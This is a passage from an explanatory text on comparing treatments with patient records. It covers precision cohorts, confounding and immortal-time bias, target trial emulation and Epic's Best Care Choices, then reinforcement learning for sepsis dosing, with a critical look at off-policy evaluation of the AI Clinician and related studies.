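Ng and colleagues, from IBM and the Massachusetts medical group Atrius Health, automated the whole process so that a doctor could use it during a visit. They used the records of about 2.5 million patients to build versions for hypertension (high blood pressure), type 2 diabetes and high cholesterol. They call the group of similar cases a precision cohort.

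The software compares decision points, which are visits where the disease was not under control and the doctor could have changed the treatment. For hypertension, a decision point was the second of two consecutive high readings no more than a year apart. The 157,942 patients with hypertension had about 733,000 decision points, an average of nearly five each.

To choose the features that define similarity, clinicians read the treatment guidelines and listed what doctors should consider when choosing a drug. These factors are likely confounders. Software generated thousands of other candidate features from the EHR and kept those that consistently helped predict whether the disease would come under control. Clinicians then reviewed the list.

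The software then measures how far apart two patients are:

Distance between patients i and j = √[(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ W Wᵀ (xᵢ − xⱼ)]

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two patients' features, and W is a table of weights learned from 50,000 decision points. In the simplest case, the distance is the square root of the weighted sum of the squared differences between the patients' features. Features that help separate controlled from uncontrolled patients get larger weights. Each disease has its own weights, so two patients can be close for hypertension but far apart for diabetes.

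The software forms the cohort in two steps. For one patient with hypertension, it first kept only the decision points that exactly matched her on the most important features, such as current drugs, which cut the number from 733,000 to about 130,000. It then ranked those by distance and kept the closest 15,000 or so.

A larger cohort gives more precise results but includes patients who are less similar. To balance the two, the researchers checked whether patients whose treatment changed resembled those whose treatment stayed the same. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. The result for this cohort was below 0.03. If the standard deviation of age were ten years, for example, the groups' average ages would differ by less than four months. The groups therefore match closely on the recorded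 features, but the comparison pools everyone whose treatment changed, so patients who received one new drug could still differ from those who received another.

Finally, the software groups the cohort by treatment decision and calculates the percentage of each group whose disease was under control at follow-up. It compares each percentage with that of patients whose treatment did not change. The doctor sees a diagram that shows better options in green and worse ones in red, with dark shades for statistically significant differences. Ng and colleagues write that their analysis does not lead to recommended actions, but a busy doctor could easily read a dark green line as a recommendation.

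Among patients similar to one person over 60 who took lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, adding either amlodipine or a thiazide diuretic gave significantly better blood pressure control. Among those similar to another person over 60 on lisinopril, only adding hydrochlorothiazide, a thiazide, improved control significantly. Amlodipine may work less well in people like the second patient, or the second group may have included too few people on amlodipine to detect a benefit.

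The records also lacked doses, so the software counted a higher dose of the same drug as no change. A very common next decision is whether to raise the dose or add a drug, but doctors could not use the tool to compare the two.

### The expected gains

In *Precision population analytics* (Tang, Miller and colleagues, 2021), the same group estimated how much patients could gain. At each decision point, they compared the outcome of the treatment the doctor chose with the best outcome that any treatment achieved among similar patients.

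| Condition | Decision points with a significantly better option | Under control with the treatment chosen | Expected with the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 66.8% | 48.0% | 65.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 59.0% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| High cholesterol | 83.5% | 31.7% | 75.3% |

The last column is a forecast based on old records. The doctors had made their decisions before the analysis, and nobody tested what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

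Choosing the treatment with the best observed result in each cohort makes the forecast too optimistic. Suppose a cohort contains five treatments, each taken by 100 patients, and each treatment controls the disease in 50% of patients. By chance, some groups will have rates above 50% and others below. The highest of the five rates will average about 56%, and with 20 treatments the highest would average about 59%. If a doctor switched patients to the treatment with the highest rate, it would still control the disease in only about 50% of them.

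Large groups and significance tests reduce this problem, but options that pass a test still tend to look better than they are. The test that Ng and colleagues used also assumes that every decision point is independent, but many came from the same patients, so the results look more certain than they are.

Confounding also inflates the forecast, and using larger groups of patients does not reduce this bias. Choosing the drug with the best forecast will tend to select the one whose forecast is most inflated by confounding.

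The forecast also assumes that every patient would take the best option and respond as well as those who took it. But doctors made no change at 81% of decision points for hypertension, 85% for diabetes and 94% for high cholesterol. Some of these patients had presumably refused another drug or had side effects from one in the past. Others may have had doctors who were slow to act.

Part of the gain is probably real, especially for cholesterol, because many of those patients were taking no drug for it and statins reliably lower it. However, a doctor can learn that from a guideline, without a cohort of similar patients. Physicians used the hypertension and diabetes versions in a pilot, but Ng and colleagues give no results for the physicians' patients and write that the method's effect on health still needs testing.

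### Three errors in a hypertension clinic

Saurabh Gombar, a physician who worked on the Stanford service, described the risks of simpler tools in an opinion piece for STAT (2024). He imagines a patient whose blood pressure is still too high after six months on a low dose of losartan. The EHR finds 10,000 similar patients and shows how they fared on half a dozen treatments. Those who took hydrochlorothiazide had the best blood pressure control and a five-year heart attack risk a few percentage points lower, so the doctor adds it. A year later the patient has gout, a painful joint disease that thiazides make more likely.

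Gombar blames several faults, including an automatic definition of "similar" that the doctor could not refine and no indication of uncertainty. He is chief medical officer of Atropos Health, which produces evidence from patient records, so he has a commercial interest in more rigorous tools.

The gout alone does not show that the doctor chose badly, because many patients would accept some risk of gout if the drug really lowered their risk of a heart attack by a few percentage points. The doctor needed to know how common gout was and whether the difference in heart attacks was real. At least three errors could have produced that difference, or a similar one in blood pressure control, even if the drugs were equally good.

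A tool that shows how similar patients fared can mislead doctors if its definition of similarity leaves out the reason for prescribing. Suppose doctors often avoid thiazides in frail patients, who are prone to dehydration and falls, and give them amlodipine instead, but the EHR does not record frailty. Over five years, 4% of robust patients and 12% of frail ones have a heart attack, whichever drug they take. If 10% of the thiazide patients and 40% of the amlodipine patients are frail, the tool will show heart attack rates of 4.8% for thiazides and 7.2% for amlodipine. The difference comes entirely from confounding by indication. Matching patients on age and blood pressure will not remove it unless those features happen to identify the frail patients, and a larger cohort will only make the difference look more certain.

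Another error is to compare patients at different points in their illness. Suppose an extra drug controls blood pressure in 60% of patients whose first drug has just failed, but in only 30% of those who have already tried several, no matter which drug the doctor adds. Doctors usually add hydrochlorothiazide early and save spironolactone, a different diuretic, for patients whom several other drugs haven't helped. If 80% of decisions to add hydrochlorothiazide and 10% of decisions to add spironolactone come just after the first drug fails, the tool will show success rates of 54% and 33%, even though the two drugs work equally well.

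Gombar expects that mixing the stages would also make the most intensive treatment look best and give patients more side effects. Matching patients exactly on their current drugs, as in the precision cohorts, helps align the stages. But a patient who tried two other drugs years ago and stopped them may have the same current list as someone who never took them.

The remaining error is to credit a treatment with patients' survival before it began. Suppose an analyst follows 2,000 patients on losartan for a year from 1 January. Doctors plan to add a thiazide for half of them in July and keep the other half on losartan alone. The thiazide has no effect on survival, and 2% of each group die every six months. By July, 20 of the patients who were due to receive the thiazide have died without taking it. The analyst sorts patients by the drugs they took, so those 20 deaths count toward the losartan-only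 group. By the end of the year, about 20 of the 980 thiazide patients (2%) and 60 of the 1,020 others (6%) have died.

The useless drug appears to prevent two-thirds of deaths. Epidemiologists call the months from January to July immortal time because patients had to survive them to be counted in the thiazide group.

### Designing the comparison like a trial

Target trial emulation, which Doutreligne and colleagues used to study albumin, can prevent most of these errors. Miguel Hernán and James Robins, who study causal inference, set out the approach in a 2016 paper. The analyst first writes a protocol for the trial they want to imitate. The table shows a possible protocol for the patient on losartan.

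| Part of the protocol | In this example | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults on losartan alone who have had two high readings in a row and never taken another blood pressure drug | Comparing patients at different points in their illness |
| Treatments compared | Add hydrochlorothiazide, add amlodipine or raise the dose of losartan | Counting a higher dose as no change |
| Time zero | The visit at which the patient becomes eligible and the doctor chooses | Immortal time |
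| Assignment | Random in a trial; with records, adjustment for the known reasons for each choice | Confounding, but only by reasons in the record |
| Follow-up | Five years from time zero in every group, unless the patient dies or leaves earlier | Giving one group more time than another |
| Outcome | Blood pressure, heart attacks, deaths and gout, defined the same way in every group | Overlooking a known side effect |
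| Analysis | Compare patients by the treatment chosen at time zero, even if they later stopped it, and report the uncertainty | Moving patients between groups because of later events |

Choosing the right time zero will not prevent immortal time if the analyst then sorts patients by drugs they started months later. Delays between the visit and the first dose also make patients harder to classify. If the protocol gives patients a month to start a new drug, someone who dies in the second week without starting one could belong to any group. One solution is to count each patient in every group until their records rule that group out, then adjust statistically for the patients removed from each group.

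The precision-cohort method follows some of this procedure by setting eligibility rules and starting follow-up at a decision point. But for hypertension, the waiting period before a blood pressure reading counted differed between groups. If the doctor changed the treatment, the software used the first reading after at least 14 days. If not, it could use a reading with no minimum wait. A new drug needs time to work, but a high reading often falls without any change in treatment, and the patients whose treatment stayed the same had less time for that to happen. Using the same waiting period for everyone would have been fairer.

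Following the protocol doesn't make doctors' treatment choices random. In the frailty example, an analyst could follow every line of the table and still find a heart attack rate 2.4 percentage points lower on the thiazide, because the record doesn't show who was frail.

Callahan and colleagues tried to emulate a target trial for their treatment comparisons and measured how often the method still went wrong. They used negative controls, which are comparisons where the true effect is known to be zero, so any effect found is an error. They found a statistically significant effect in 27 of 137 negative controls from one reference list (20%) and 7 of 42 from another (17%), whereas chance alone would produce about 5%. Some of the excess may reflect mistakes in the reference lists, but much of it is probably bias that the matching did not remove.

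The researchers also repeated some of the consultations using insurance claims. Results from Stanford's records agreed with those from one claims database for 68% of outcomes and with those from another for 74%. They counted two results as agreeing if both showed a significant effect in the same direction or neither showed a significant effect. Repeating an analysis in other databases gives some protection against quirks of a single hospital but little against confounding, because if doctors everywhere avoid thiazides in frail patients, every database will contain the same bias. Comparing the results with a randomised trial of the same question, where one exists, is a better check.

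### Patients with few matches

These tools could help most with patients unlike those in trials, but such patients are also hard to match. When Ng and colleagues grouped their hypertension decision points by the features that had to match exactly, they got 32,656 groups. The ten largest groups contained 40% of the decision points, while 70% of the groups had fewer than five decision points each.

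Pinho, Meijer and de Graaf (2024), in *Deriving Treatment Decision Support From Dutch Electronic Health Records*, adapted the method to the records of 11,490 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes. The software worked, but there were generally too few similar patients to show that any option was significantly better. They concluded that clinical use would require more data. A looser definition of "similar" would provide more patients, but they would be less like the patient being treated, which would weaken the reason for using the tool.

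A doctor still has to choose a treatment for a patient who would have been excluded from every relevant trial. Without records of similar patients, the doctor may have to rely on a trial of very different people or on memories of a few earlier patients, which are also confounded and cover far fewer cases. A careful report on similar patients could improve on both if it states how many patients it covers and how uncertain its results are. It is harder to justify overriding a good trial that included patients like this one because similar patients in the records did better on another drug.

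### Epic's Best Care Choices

Epic, an American company that sells EHR software, has far more data. Its customers pool patient records, with names removed, in a database called Cosmos, which Epic has also used to train a generative model. According to Epic's *Cosmos* page, the database covers 310 million patients, 2,336 hospitals and 51,900 clinics. A database this large should help with rare combinations of illnesses, but it still lacks any reasons for prescribing that doctors didn't record.

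Epic's tool for comparing similar patients is Best Care Choices for My Patient. The company announced plans for a pilot, beginning with hypertension, in *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022). In Healthcare Innovation's *Epic to Pilot Decision Support Tools Using Real-World Data*, Johnston Thayer, a nurse and director at Epic, gave the example of a newly diagnosed patient whose doctor would see which drugs similar patients had taken and how far their blood pressure had fallen. Thayer said that similarity would be based on age, other illnesses and previous treatments, among other factors. Including previous treatments should help to compare patients at the same point in their illness.

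Phil Lindemann, a vice president at Epic, went further in WisBusiness' *Epic rolling out personalized care data tool this summer*. He suggested finding out which treatment had led to the fewest strokes or heart attacks in similar patients, "and maybe we'll pick that medication instead". Choosing a medication this way is safe only if the comparison is free of the errors in the losartan example.

By August 2026, 60 organisations were early adopters of the tool, according to TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026). It now shows how common a diagnosis is among similar patients, which other diagnoses might fit, and how patients fared on different treatments. Epic has also included it in Ergo Visit, a new product that helps doctors prepare for and conduct appointments. Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first organisation to use Ergo Visit (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets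 outpatient visits with new AI tool*).

TechTarget also reports that the early adopters sometimes found that the most common drug was not the best one for a certain type of patient. Another drug may work better for those patients, but it would also appear better if doctors reserved it for healthier people. The article gives no figures that would help distinguish between these explanations.

In these public accounts, Epic does not explain whether or how the tool adjusts for confounding, or when it starts counting a patient's outcomes. On its Cosmos page, Epic lists 269 publications that used Cosmos data, but it does not identify any as a test of Best Care Choices. Those papers may show that the data are useful for research without showing that an automatic comparison of two drugs is correct.

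Independent researchers have tested some of Epic's other software. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review in which researchers at Northwell Health combined 22 studies of Epic's models for predicting events such as sepsis and hospital readmission. On average, the models performed worse than Epic had reported, and the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models and that a newer sepsis model had since passed an independent test at four health systems.

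The review did not cover Best Care Choices, which would be harder to test. A hospital can check a sepsis prediction by waiting to see which patients develop sepsis, but it cannot see how a patient would have fared on a drug she didn't take. The hospital could still ask Epic to run the tool on negative controls, as the Stanford team did with its own method, and publish how often the tool finds effects that do not exist.

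## The AI Clinician: learning sepsis treatment by reinforcement learning

The tools described so far advise on one decision at a time. A patient in intensive care may need a new decision every few hours, and each one affects the options for the next. This is especially true of sepsis, in which blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure falls. Doctors give intravenous fluids to refill the vessels and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the vessels, to raise the pressure. But excess fluid collects in the lungs and other organs, and a high dose of vasopressor can deprive tissues of blood. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when to start.

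In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Much of the later debate about how to test such systems has concerned this one or used the same patient records.

### From hospital records to a policy

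The training data came from MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database used to build many medication recommenders. Komorowski and colleagues selected 17,083 sepsis admissions and trained the system on 80% of them. They took up to 72 hours of data from each stay, divided it into four-hour blocks, and extracted 48 variables for each block, including blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar values. Each group is a state, so a patient's stay becomes a list of state numbers, such as 517, 512, 230.

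In each state the system chooses among 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The lowest level of each is zero, and each of the other four covers a quarter of the doses that doctors gave.

Next, the researchers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action. If 20 patients in state 517 received a certain combination and five of them were in state 230 four hours later, the model's probability for that move is 25%. The researchers excluded moves that occurred fewer than five times, so that the system would recommend only treatments that doctors had used fairly often. Even so, the training records contain an average of only about ten blocks for each of the 18,750 combinations of state and action.

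A stay earns +100 if the patient is alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. The value of an action is the reward it leads to on average:

Value of action a in state s = Σ over next states s′ of (probability of moving from s to s′ after a) × (reward on reaching s′ + 0.99 × value of s′)

The factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose that after one action, 85% of patients survive and 15% die, with no further decisions. The value of this action is 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70. After a second action, half the patients recover at once and half move to a state worth 60. The value of the second action is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 60 = 79.7, so it is the better choice even though fewer patients recover immediately.

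The value of a state depends on how the policy will treat patients who reach it. Komorowski and colleagues therefore used policy iteration, which starts with a random action for every state and calculates each state's value under those actions. It then switches each state to the action with the highest value and repeats both steps until no action changes.

This procedure finds the best policy for the model, which may not be best for patients. Patients in the same state get the same recommendation whether they arrived there by improving or by getting worse. The policy also depends heavily on how patients are grouped into states. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a similar sepsis policy with 100 states, then repeated the clustering from different random starting points. The new policies chose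 the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time.

### The claim against doctors

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI Clinician and picked the one with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals, using survival in hospital as the outcome because that database did not include 90-day survival. The estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI policy. On average, the AI policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, whereas patients had received them 17% of the time.

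An average of 84.5 points implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, compared with the 16.4% who actually died in hospital. According to the same paper, all attempts in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed. It would be extraordinary if hospitals could halve deaths just by changing the doses of two treatments they already used.

The researchers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the recommended doses, and rose as the doses given were further above or below those recommended, forming a U shape on a graph.

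In *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, a news release from Imperial College London, where several of the researchers worked, Wighton reported that the technology "was found to predict the best treatment strategy for patients". The researchers were more careful in the paper, acknowledging that the system would need testing in clinical trials because all its results came from old records.

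### Importance sampling

Trying an unproven policy on patients could kill some of them. Researchers therefore use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from the records of patients treated under a different one. Komorowski and colleagues used a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen:

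Estimated value of π = (1/N) × Σ over patients n of wₙRₙ

wₙ = product over decisions t of π(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

N is the number of patients and Rₙ is the reward for patient n. π is the new policy and π₀ is the doctors' policy. Each fraction compares how likely the two policies were to choose the treatment the patient got.

Suppose doctors give a certain dose to 20% of patients in some state, and the new policy always gives it. A patient who got that dose has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, because she also represents four similar patients who got something else. If her next treatment also matches the policy and was again given to 20% of similar patients, her weight becomes 25. If her doctor ever chooses a treatment the policy would not, her weight falls to zero and she no longer affects the estimate.

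With enough patients, and with every confounder in the data, this method gives the right answer on average. With a realistic number of patients, its estimates can be very inaccurate, because a few patients may have enormous weights. In experiments by Gottesman and colleagues, some estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which keeps the result within range but introduces some bias. Komorowski and colleagues used a weighted method of this kind.

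The researchers also had to estimate π₀, the doctors' policy, from the records. When they varied that estimate 500 times while keeping the AI policy fixed, the lower confidence limit for the AI policy was above the upper limit for doctors 66.4% of the time. The AI policy's advantage therefore depended partly on how the researchers modelled the doctors.

### How few patients count

The number of patients who inform such an estimate, the effective sample size, can be far smaller than the number in the database. Suppose a policy agrees with doctors at 75% of decisions, and that each stay has 15 decisions. If agreement at one decision is independent of agreement at the others, the share of patients whose treatment matches throughout is

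0.75¹⁵ ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3%. In a test set of 3,855 patients, that is about 50 people.

Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero under their learned policy. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients throughout. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), a commentary whose authors include Komorowski and two of his colleagues on the AI Clinician, reported the learned policy's effective sample as "only a few dozen".

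The patients who match also tend to have shorter stays. At 75% agreement, a patient with four decisions is about 24 times as likely to match throughout as one with 15. The 25 patients in the experiment stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. An estimate that appears to cover thousands of people with sepsis may therefore be based on a few who were in intensive care for less than a day.

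A single disagreement between the doctor and the AI policy would have removed a patient from the evaluation, so Komorowski and colleagues modified the policy for this step to choose its preferred action 99% of the time and one of the others 1% of the time. Every patient then has some weight, but often very little. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, one disagreement makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, assuming doctors were equally likely to choose either action.

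The *Guidelines* conclude that reinforcement learning from records will be most reliable for refining current practice. A policy close to what doctors already do can be tested on more patients, because more of them were treated as it recommends. A radically new policy might be better, but the records can provide little evidence either way.

### Why giving no drugs can look best

In the original AI Clinician paper, Komorowski and colleagues also estimated the value of a policy that never gives fluid or vasopressor, for comparison. This policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions, which was a warning sign.

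Confounding by indication can produce this result even with many patients. Suppose 1,000 patients fall into the same state, but half of them are sicker than their recorded measurements show. Doctors at the bedside notice this and give a vasopressor to 450 of the 500 sicker patients and only 50 of the others. The drug cuts the death rate from 60% to 40% in the sicker patients and from 8% to 4% in the rest.

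Of the 500 patients who got the drug, 182 died (36.4%), compared with 66 of the 500 who did not (13.2%). When importance sampling evaluates the no-drug policy, it gives each treated patient a weight of zero and each untreated patient a weight of 2, because doctors withheld the drug from half the patients in this state. The table uses the AI Clinician's rewards and ignores the 0.99 discount factor.

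| Policy | Estimated value | Value if doctors followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own choices | 50.4 (24.8% die) | 50.4 (24.8% die) |
| No drug for anyone | 73.6 (13.2% die) | 32 (34% die) |
| Drug for everyone | 27.2 (36.4% die) | 56 (22% die) |

The estimates rank the three policies in the reverse of their true order because the weights depend on the recorded state, which does not show which patients were sicker.

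Recording severity would fix this example, because 50 of the sicker patients went untreated and their outcomes could be used to estimate how the others would have fared without treatment. In real intensive care there may be few such patients, because doctors treat practically everyone in severe shock. The patients who receive neither drug during their whole stay are then mostly low-risk. Gottesman and colleagues got the same result with one of their weighted estimators, which rated the no-treatment policy above the doctors' policy, the learned policy and a random one.

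The same problem can affect the policy itself. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had almost no data on the effects of minimal treatment, so it rated that option above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results. The AI Clinician excludes rarely used treatments, which offers some protection against this, although five cases are not much evidence about a treatment.

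They also tested the U-shaped graph by drawing it for their learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. All three produced the same shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. Most of the recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses that doctors gave, so a big gap between the recommended and actual dose usually meant that the patient had received a lot of the drug, and those patients were the sickest. Finding the lowest mortality where the two doses matched therefore isn't evidence that a policy is good.

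### Jeter's critique and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, drew attention to the no-drug result and asked how not treating people with sepsis could be more valuable on average. They had requested the system's code but not yet received it, so they built their own version from the published description. They used 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and shortened the time blocks from four hours to one.

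Their version also appeared to outperform the doctors. Its best policy had an estimated value of 40, equivalent to a death rate of about 30%, while 40% of the patients had died. They plotted its advice for one patient. For much of a 15-hour period, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg, the usual minimum target, yet the policy recommended neither fluid nor vasopressor.

Jeter and colleagues blamed the evaluation, in which a policy can score well by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors. It hardly counts against a policy that would have treated the patient differently, because the evaluation then gives that patient a statistical weight close to zero.

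They also objected to the four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover on a vasopressor within one block. The average for that block may look normal, so the system could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Some of their objections are strong. Jeter's group had tested a different model on a much sicker set of patients, which left out the difficult decision of whether to start a drug. One patient's chart also shows little about how a policy usually behaves, and this chart was odd because the patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, perhaps for reasons the data did not record.

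The reply accepted that the no-drug policy's score was misleading, because the estimator "only evaluates the healthiest patients" for that policy. It argued that the AI policy did not have this problem, because that policy recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. According to the reply, a strong bias toward untreated patients would have led the system to recommend no treatment in most cases.

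This counters the criticism that the AI policy simply avoids treating people, but it doesn't establish that the estimate of 84.5 is right. The estimator can rank a plainly dangerous policy above doctors' actual care, so its ranking of another policy needs independent support before anyone relies on it. The patients who matched the AI policy may have been unusual in a different way from those who received no drugs.

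Komorowski and colleagues also checked the model by simulating 2.5 million patient stays under the doctors' policy. It predicted a death rate of 22.47%, almost identical to the actual 22.5%. As with the outcome predictor in the 1,000-patient example, a model can predict accurately under usual care and still be wrong about a change in care. They also showed that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. In the remaining states, nearly a third of the total, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

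The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted some reward for maintaining blood pressure, so that the system would learn what vasopressors do. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments can improve short-term measurements while making survival worse. The *Guidelines* similarly warn that a system rewarded only for blood pressure may overdose patients on vasopressors. Survival is the better goal, but it gives only one signal at the end of a long stay, so it is hard to tell which decision helped.

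The two sides disagreed less about safety than the tone of their exchange suggests. The reply described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device that directly recommends doses.

### Rules against hazardous doses

Several of the same researchers later worked with safety engineers on a different approach. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards in sepsis treatment. They turned these into unsafe scenarios, which are combinations of patient condition and dose that the system should avoid.

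In three of the four scenarios, tested on a subset of MIMIC-III, the original AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous doses than doctors did. In the fourth, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage hazardous choices and trained a new version. It was safer by the same measures, and its estimated performance did not fall.

This is a useful addition because checking whether a dose breaks a rule doesn't require an estimate of what would have happened under another treatment. A hospital could run the same check on every new version. But the rules cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, and a policy can avoid all four hazards and still choose worse doses than a doctor would. The comparison with doctors is also uncertain. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some of the doctors' apparently hazardous decisions may have had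 good reasons that the data did not include. They did not test whether patients treated on the system's advice would be more likely to survive.

### Newer estimators

Many recent studies use fitted Q-evaluation, which doesn't need patients whose whole treatment matches the policy. It trains a model to predict the total future reward for taking action a in state s and following the new policy from then on. The model's predictions should satisfy

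Q(s, a) = r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a factor such as 0.99 that discounts later rewards. Every recorded step helps to train the model, so far fewer data go to waste. In return, the estimate depends on the model's guesses about treatments that doctors rarely gave, and it still assumes that the state contains every confounder.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) shows how a policy can score well on this measure and still give worrying advice. Ren and Liao trained two systems on MIMIC-III. MedDT was trained mainly to reproduce doctors' doses, and its inputs included the doses the patient had already received. HCT-RL was not given earlier doses and included several features meant to reduce confounding. MedDT reproduced the doctors' doses more accurately and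 had a slightly higher estimated value, 65.3 compared with 63.4.

The researchers then altered only the patients' lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment, and a rising level is usually a reason to give more. HCT-RL increased its combined dose of fluid and vasopressor by about 10% over the range of lactate levels. MedDT reduced its dose by about 15% at moderate to high levels, then partly reversed the reduction at the highest levels.

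Ren and Liao suspect that MedDT learned this from dying patients. When doctors and families decide to stop life-prolonging treatment and focus on comfort, staff withdraw vasopressors even though the patient's lactate may be very high. The records do not label these decisions, so the withdrawal can look like a medical response to lactate. Komorowski and colleagues had anticipated the problem and excluded patients who died within 24 hours of the end of data collection after doctors had stopped their vasopressors. This removes the clearest cases but not those in which doctors decided against raising the dose.

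The explanation is plausible, but nobody can check it without labels. The test measures agreement with guidelines, not survival, and there may be no real patients whose lactate rises sharply while nothing else changes. Ren and Liao also designed both the test and the system that passed it. Still, a doctor would want to know if a system recommends less treatment as a patient seems to get worse, and the standard scores did not show this.

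Other studies suggest that estimates of how well sepsis policies perform depend heavily on the method. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. Results varied considerably with the measure and with how researchers defined the problem, and random policies sometimes beat the learned ones. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, compared three learning methods using importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. All three gave more vasopressor at low blood pressure, as a doctor would, but the performance estimates varied so much that their confidence intervals overlapped.

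*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used the MIMIC-III sepsis records to study a much simpler question, whether it is better to give intravenous fluid always or never. The outcome was a total based on organ-failure scores, where lower was better. A standard estimator gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with widely overlapping intervals. A new estimator, which allowed for treatment decisions not recorded in the data, gave 62.1 and 68.6, with no overlap. Whether fluid appeared to help therefore depended on the estimator, which is reason for a lot of caution about claims to know the best of 25 doses for each of 750 states.

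Developers are now applying language models to the same task. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a system that tries to balance imitating doctors against improving predicted outcomes. It writes its explanation only after selecting a treatment, so the explanation cannot influence the choice. A doctor should not take even a persuasive explanation as the reason for the advice. The system assigns a probability to each treatment in a fixed set so that researchers can estimate its value by off-policy evaluation. That estimate is subject to the same problems as the AI Clinician's.

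### A gain that disappeared in stroke care

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found a similar weakness outside sepsis. Rhee, who works for the South Korean company JLK, used records of 44,894 stroke patients from 20 hospitals. The policy chose among six drug combinations, mostly to prevent further clots. The reward depended mainly on each patient's disability three months later, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead).

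Importance sampling was useless here because the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients, or fewer than 100 people. Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation instead. With a reward that also penalised early deterioration, the learned policy appeared to beat doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The gain also seemed robust to unmeasured confounding. By an approximate calculation, a hidden confounder would have needed associations with treatment and outcome equivalent to risk ratios of about 18 to explain it.

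Rhee then removed baseline prognosis from the reward. A separate model predicted each patient's disability from information that excluded treatment, and the new reward depended on whether the patient did better or worse than predicted. The reward was now positive for a patient predicted to score 4 who scored 3, and zero for one predicted to score 1 who scored 1. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early deterioration in the same way. The gain shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer significant (p = 0.291).

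The two policies start with the same patients, so subtracting the same forecast from each patient's result should, in principle, leave any true difference between the policies unchanged. If the estimate shrinks, it must have depended partly on how ill the patients were at the start.

In the three-month comparison, the adjustment may not explain the whole difference, because the original reward also included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, and the adjusted one did not. Rhee also ran a version with one-year disability scores for 35,744 patients, where the original reward for the final outcome had no such extras. With the adjusted reward, the apparent gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

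The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate. Adding that back would not change much, since a gain of 0.0101 is about 6% of one point on the disability scale. These hospitals already followed guidelines closely, and nearly all the recorded information stayed the same between the two decisions in each stay. Reinforcement learning therefore had little room to improve on doctors or benefit from planning ahead. The study is a good warning about evaluation, but it doesn't show that the method would fail where practice varies more and patients' conditions change by the hour, as in sepsis.

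### Testing on patients

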